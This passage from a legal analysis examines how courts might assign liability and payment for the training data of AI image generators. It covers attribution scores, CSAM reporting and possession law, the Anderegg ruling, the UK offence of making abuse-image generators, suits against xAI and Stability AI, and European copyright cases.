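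Another approach is to divide responsibility into shares. A standard method from game theory, the Shapley value, adds the photographs in random order and gives the credit to whichever one completes the result. In this example that is the thousandth, and each photograph is equally likely to be in that place:

share of one photograph = 1 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02%

If a court valued the whole contribution at £10,000, each photograph's share would be £2.

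The US Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a survivor known as Amy, whose pictures thousands of other people had viewed. Amy asked for about $3.4 million for lost income and treatment. Her losses would have been much the same without Paroline, so under a strict but-for test she would have received nothing from him, and probably nothing from any other single possessor. The court rejected that outcome, but it also refused to make him pay for everything. It told judges to set an amount that fitted his relative role in causing her losses, but gave them no formula. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each such defendant.

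Courts have also divided liability by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't prove which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their sales. This approach worked because the companies sold the same drug and were all allegedly at fault. But training pictures differ in their effects, and the people who took them have usually done nothing wrong.

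The main objection to turning attribution scores into shares of liability is that the owners of 5,000 dog photographs shouldn't have to pay for a fraudulent advertisement just because a model learned from their pictures what a Bedlington looks like. A court that divides liability has to divide it among people such as the developer, the host and the user, and no attribution method measures their shares.

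The but-for test often works better when applied to a decision. For example, we can ask whether the model would have drawn Bedlingtons if the developer had left out the breed, or whether Grok would have edited a stranger's photograph if X had not added the one-click feature. Retraining without the whole category can help answer such questions about data, as can GUDA's approximation, which takes less compute. For product decisions, a company's tests and logs can help.

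### Reporting and possessing abuse material

American law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. A developer that never scans its training data may therefore have nothing to report. The duty applies to companies that provide communication or remote computing services, so a volunteer group that only publishes a list of links may not have to report anything.

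Britain also now requires certain services on which users share content to register with the National Crime Agency and report the child sexual abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act rules*. This duty can apply to a social network, but probably not to a company that only crawls the web for training pictures.

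Possession is the bigger risk for dataset researchers. The main American offences require knowledge, which protects someone who downloaded NudeNet without knowing that it contained abuse images. That protection weakens once the person learns about the images. A narrow defence also covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but it wouldn't cover a dataset with hundreds. A researcher who suspects that a collection contains CSAM should therefore stop using it and contact a hotline or a lawyer rather than look through the pictures for proof.

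#### United States v. Anderegg

A recent US appeal makes it more important to know whether an image shows a real child. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children. He is charged with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring some to a child under 16, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026).

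On 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that the federal law against possessing such obscene images was unconstitutional as applied to images Anderegg kept at home. It relied on two Supreme Court decisions, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who keep obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on sexual images made without real children. The appeals court found that these decisions had already rejected every justification the government offered.

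The ruling concerned only the possession charge and does not make AI-generated CSAM legal in general. PACT, an American child-protection group, points out that it covers images that do not depict a particular child. It also binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The panel was unanimous, but Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge wrote separately that courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance because the technology has advanced so far.

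*Ashcroft* distinguished virtual images from photographs partly because making a virtual image need not involve abusing a child. A prosecutor might reply that a model trained on abuse images does depend on real victims. To support this, the prosecutor would have to show that those images were in the training data and affected what the model produced. The audits of LAION-5B provide some evidence that they were in the data, but none that they affected the output. Even with proof of both, a court might decide that the connection was too remote.

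#### The British offence of making an image generator

Britain criminalises the tool as well as the image. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" to create child sexual abuse images or make them easier to create. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the wording can cover an adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it is guilty too.

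People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. That defence doesn't apply to making or adapting one. An internet host that stores a user's file isn't guilty if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. A host may find it hard to claim ignorance after receiving a report from a hotline.

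The offence depends on the tool's purpose, not its training data. A prosecutor wouldn't need an attribution score, although a folder of abuse images used to train an adapter would be strong evidence of its purpose. The offence does not appear to cover an ordinary image generator that somebody misuses. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The factsheet is not part of the statute, but the words "made or adapted for use" support this reading.

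Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April 2026, but under the Act's commencement rules, ministers have to bring section 72 into force separately. They had not done so by late August, when the Act's official text still marked the section as prospective. Making, possessing or distributing the images themselves, including those made with AI, was already illegal in Britain.

The Act also addresses a recurring problem in research on filtering, that testing whether a model can produce abuse images may itself be a crime. Since 29 June 2026, ministers have been able to create a defence for people they authorise to test technology. These testers could investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce such material, or whether a tool could be used to produce it. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and suspend it.

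The Act only gives ministers the power to create a defence, so researchers can't rely on one until ministers have made the regulations and authorised those researchers. An authorised team might then be able to check directly what Cretu and colleagues could only approximate with images of children wearing glasses. It is less clear whether the defence would also cover searching a dataset, because the Act refers to testing technology.

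The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wants the European Union, which is revising its directive on child sexual abuse, to require developers to test their systems before release. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* objects that "Permitting testing is not the same as requiring it". If testing is optional, a victim suing for negligence has to persuade a court that a careful developer would have done it, but if the law requires testing, failing to test is itself a breach.

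### Suits against xAI and Stability AI

Several victims in the United States have sued developers, and their cases depend on quite different evidence. The three teenagers from Tennessee say someone used Grok to turn real photographs of them into abuse images. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing them, alleges that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from a generator that could do this, that it refused to adopt standard safeguards, and that it licensed the technology to other companies' apps.

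The plaintiffs suing xAI don't need training data attribution, because they know which photographs the user started from. The dispute is over what xAI knew, how much control it had and what duty it owed them. Useful evidence would include the company's safety tests, its complaint records and the requests it received from the user's account.

Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit in July 2026, and it now also names Stability AI, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands*. The plaintiffs also accuse Musk's company of failing to share enough information with the authorities about an alleged perpetrator. The training data is irrelevant to that claim, which concerns what the company did after the images were made.

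A survivor of childhood abuse filed another suit against xAI in San Jose on 26 August. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that she accuses the company of training Grok on images of her abuse, and then on images that Grok had generated. She also says Grok has produced new abuse images with her likeness. She wants the court to order xAI to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated, and to let her represent a group that could include thousands of people. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* notes that Musk had claimed to know of "literally zero" CSAM made with Grok.

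These are allegations, and the training data matters here because the survivor has to show that images of her were in it. A hotline could compare the hashes of known images of her with any hashes in xAI's records, without lawyers having to view the pictures. If xAI deleted the files without recording their hashes, the best remaining evidence might be its download logs or old copies of the datasets it used.

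It would be much harder to prove that those images caused the new ones. A user could have uploaded a photograph of the survivor, or the model could have learned her face from publicly available pictures of her as a child. Nobody can lawfully settle this by repeatedly generating abuse images and comparing them.

A victim might not need to show that pictures of her influenced Grok's output. Federal law allows victims of certain child sexual exploitation offences, including knowing possession of CSAM, to claim $150,000 if the offence injured them, without proving the size of their loss. To bring a claim based on possession, she would have to prove that xAI knowingly possessed the pictures and that this injured her. The claim would be serious even if the pictures had no measurable effect on the model.

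### Is a model a copy of its training pictures?

In copyright cases, the claimant has to identify a copy. In November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether a trained model can contain one.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A record of where each training run happened could have mattered more to that claim than any measurement of influence. Getty won a limited trademark claim over early versions of the model that had generated pictures with Getty's watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

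A week after the London ruling, a Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and was therefore itself a reproduction of them, even though they existed only as values spread across its weights. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the people who typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

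The rulings are less contradictory than they appear, because the courts applied different laws to different evidence. In the Munich case, the model's outputs showed that it had memorised particular works. For images, the equivalent evidence would come from the test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which looks for the same picture across 500 seeds. The Munich reasoning would help a photographer whose picture the model keeps reproducing, but it would be of little use to one whose picture only helped the model learn what a beach looks like.

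German courts have also considered the earlier step of building a dataset. In *Kneschke v. LAION*, the photographer Robert Kneschke objected to LAION downloading one of his pictures to check whether it matched its caption. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because German law allows copying for scientific research and LAION had released the dataset free of charge. Companies also used the dataset, but that didn't change the outcome. A higher court upheld the result in December 2025. It added that the website's ban on automated copying did not count as the machine-readable objection the law required, because it was written in ordinary language.

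Under the German ruling, finding a photograph in LAION-5B doesn't prove that LAION infringed copyright. The court didn't decide whether a company could lawfully train a commercial model on the photograph, or whether the photograph's presence in the dataset breached somebody's privacy. The ruling also doesn't permit anyone to collect CSAM.

### Attribution scores as evidence

Researchers who develop attribution methods are cautious about their use in disputes. Liu and colleagues warn that TID's scores alone prove neither copying nor a right to compensation, and they advise considering the scores alongside independent evidence and the context.

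Deciding whether an output copies a particular picture usually requires comparing the two. A photograph can get a high attribution score even if it looks nothing like the output, as the foggy harbour did in the earlier example. A photographer might also have a good copyright claim over an output that nearly copies their photograph, even if the photograph gets a low score because the training data contains 100 duplicates of it. An attribution score can therefore be accurate without showing whether a copyright claim is valid.

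Experiments with a known answer would help courts decide how far to trust an attribution method. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed one for language models in *DataDignity*. They wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models further on them, and asked questions that each article could answer. The attribution methods had to find the article that supported the model's reply. The researchers also included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A method that detects only resemblance should wrongly select these decoys.

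Averaged over plain and disguised questions, the best ordinary search put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. The researchers' own method, trained partly on such decoys, did so 52.2% of the time. It still failed on almost half the questions, even though the collection covered fewer than 4,000 invented subjects and always contained a correct answer. The result doesn't carry over directly to images, and the task was to find supporting documents, not to measure the effect of removing them. But before accepting a ranking of photographs, a court could reasonably ask for a similar test with decoys that show the same subject as the true source.

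An attribution report is most useful in court for choosing what to examine next. It could justify asking a developer for its licence for a particular collection, or retraining a small model without that collection. If the report were the only evidence that one photographer's work caused one output, it would be open to the objections about redundancy and disagreement between methods that arose from the retraining experiments.

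### Paying creators by attribution score

Some people want to use attribution to pay creators, even when nobody has broken the law. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes using the Shapley value to divide revenue. The developer would train models on different combinations of rights holders' collections and measure how likely each model was to generate a given image. Each rights holder's payment would depend on how much, on average, adding their collection raised that likelihood.

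This has the advantage of treating interchangeable collections equally. If two photographers supply equally useful pictures of Bedlingtons, they get the same payment, even if the model could have done without either one. The difficulty is the number of models:

possible combinations = 2^(number of rights holders)

Ten rights holders can be combined in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. Sampling the combinations reduces the work but makes the payments less certain. The proposal seems practical for a few large picture agencies, but much less practical if it has to cover everyone who has ever posted a photograph.

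Attribution methods that need less computation could replace the retraining, but many only rank pictures. Suppose a method gives one picture a score of 4 and another a score of 2. If payment is proportional to score, the first earns twice as much as the second. Squaring the scores gives 16 and 4, so the first would earn four times as much, although the ranking hasn't changed. Retraining tests can't show which payment would be fair, because they check only whether the top-ranked pictures matter as a group.

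Payments would also give people a reason to cheat, for example by posting many slightly different copies of a picture to collect several shares. And the payments could be tiny. If a service charges 10 cents for an image and sets aside a fifth of that for creators, 5,000 equal contributors would each get 0.0004 cents. The woman's photograph would have to contribute to 2,500 such images to earn one cent.

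Simpler payment schemes don't measure influence. Adobe's first bonus for photographers whose work trained Firefly depended on how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. That may be unfair to someone with one highly influential picture, but contributors can understand and check the calculation. For ordinary pictures, a negotiated fee for a collection seems easier to defend at present than a separate royalty for each output. Payment is the wrong remedy for private or abusive pictures, because the person shown usually wants the picture removed.

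### Three cases

#### A near-copy of a known photograph

Suppose a user asks for a Bedlington terrier on a beach and gets an exact copy of the woman's photograph, down to the pebbles. She would first rule out that the user uploaded it, using the service's logs if she can get them. If the model also produces the copy with new random seeds, and her picture was online before training, the model has almost certainly memorised it or another copy of it, and influence scores would add almost no further evidence.

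The developer is the most likely to be held responsible. The claimant would have to show that she owns the copyright and that neither she nor anyone acting for her had licensed the picture. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model might count as a copy, and the developer would be responsible for an output that a simple prompt produced. In Britain, the London ruling makes a claim over the model's weights harder, but it doesn't decide who is liable for reproducing her picture in an output.

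The user might also be responsible for publishing the picture, especially after she complained. LAION would have a strong defence in Germany for building the dataset. A site that copied her photograph without permission could be liable for that copy, whether or not the developer used it.

If the near-copy were of a known abuse image, nobody should try to reproduce it. A hotline or the police would compare it with the original and check the developer's hashes. A match could show that the model was trained on the victim's picture, but criminal liability for possession would usually depend on what the developer knew. A developer that kept distributing the model after learning of the match would be in a much worse legal position.

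#### A combination with no close source

Police find a realistic abuse image on a man's computer. It matches no known picture, and nobody can identify the child. The man typed a prompt into an ordinary open model that someone else had trained.

The evidence against him would be the image, the saved prompt, the software's logs and any messages in which he shared the image. None of this requires a search of the training data. In Britain he could be guilty of making and possessing the image. In the three states of the Seventh Circuit, *Anderegg* would protect him from the federal charge of possessing the image at home if it shows no particular child, but the ruling wouldn't settle a charge of distributing it.

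The families whose holiday photographs were used to train the model are not responsible for the image, and neither are the adults in the lawful pornography it was trained on. A case against the developer would have to rest on its decision to train on both photographs of children and pornography, or to release the model without adequate safeguards. Thorn's recommendations, published in April 2024, are evidence that a developer knew or should have known of the risk from then on. Training records could show whether the developer followed them.

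The developer could reply that separating the pictures wouldn't have prevented this image. Cretu and colleagues' experiment supports that defence, since their filter gave so little protection. The victim's lawyers would do better to identify a safeguard that would probably have worked, such as refusing prompts for these images on a hosted service. Users may be able to remove most safeguards from an open model, so the main dispute would be over the developer's decision to release the weights. Whether the developer had a duty not to release them is unsettled.

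#### A likeness made with an adapter

One person may train an adapter on pictures of a real girl and post it on a forum, and another may use it to make abuse images of her. A British government factsheet describes a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, so such cases are fairly common.

The most important evidence is the adapter file, along with any training pictures still on the maker's computer. Police could also make two harmless portraits from the same seed, one with the adapter and one without. If the girl's face appears only with the adapter, the adapter supplied the likeness. Testing influence this way takes far less computing than retraining the base model, but it doesn't identify which of the maker's pictures mattered most.

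The adapter's maker is responsible first, because they chose the child, collected the pictures and trained the adapter. Once section 72 is in force in Britain, making or supplying an adapter for this purpose will be an offence even if the police never find an image made with it. If the maker used abuse images of the girl, they can also be charged with possessing them. The person who generated the new images is separately responsible for making them, and the prompt and output are usually enough to prove it.

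Neither of them can rely on *Anderegg*, because these images show a particular child. American law treats a sexual image altered to show an identifiable child as child pornography, even if the original picture was innocent. If the victim were an adult, the abuse-image offences wouldn't apply, but English law also makes it a crime to create fake intimate images of them without their consent.

The forum's liability would depend mainly on what its operators knew and how they responded. A host that removed the adapter promptly after the first report would have a good defence under the British Act, while one that advertised the file by the victim's name would not. The developer of the base model is less directly involved, because it neither chose the girl nor had her pictures. To hold it responsible, her lawyers would need evidence about its own conduct, such as records showing that it was warned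 internally that people were using the model in this way and decided not to add a practical safeguard.
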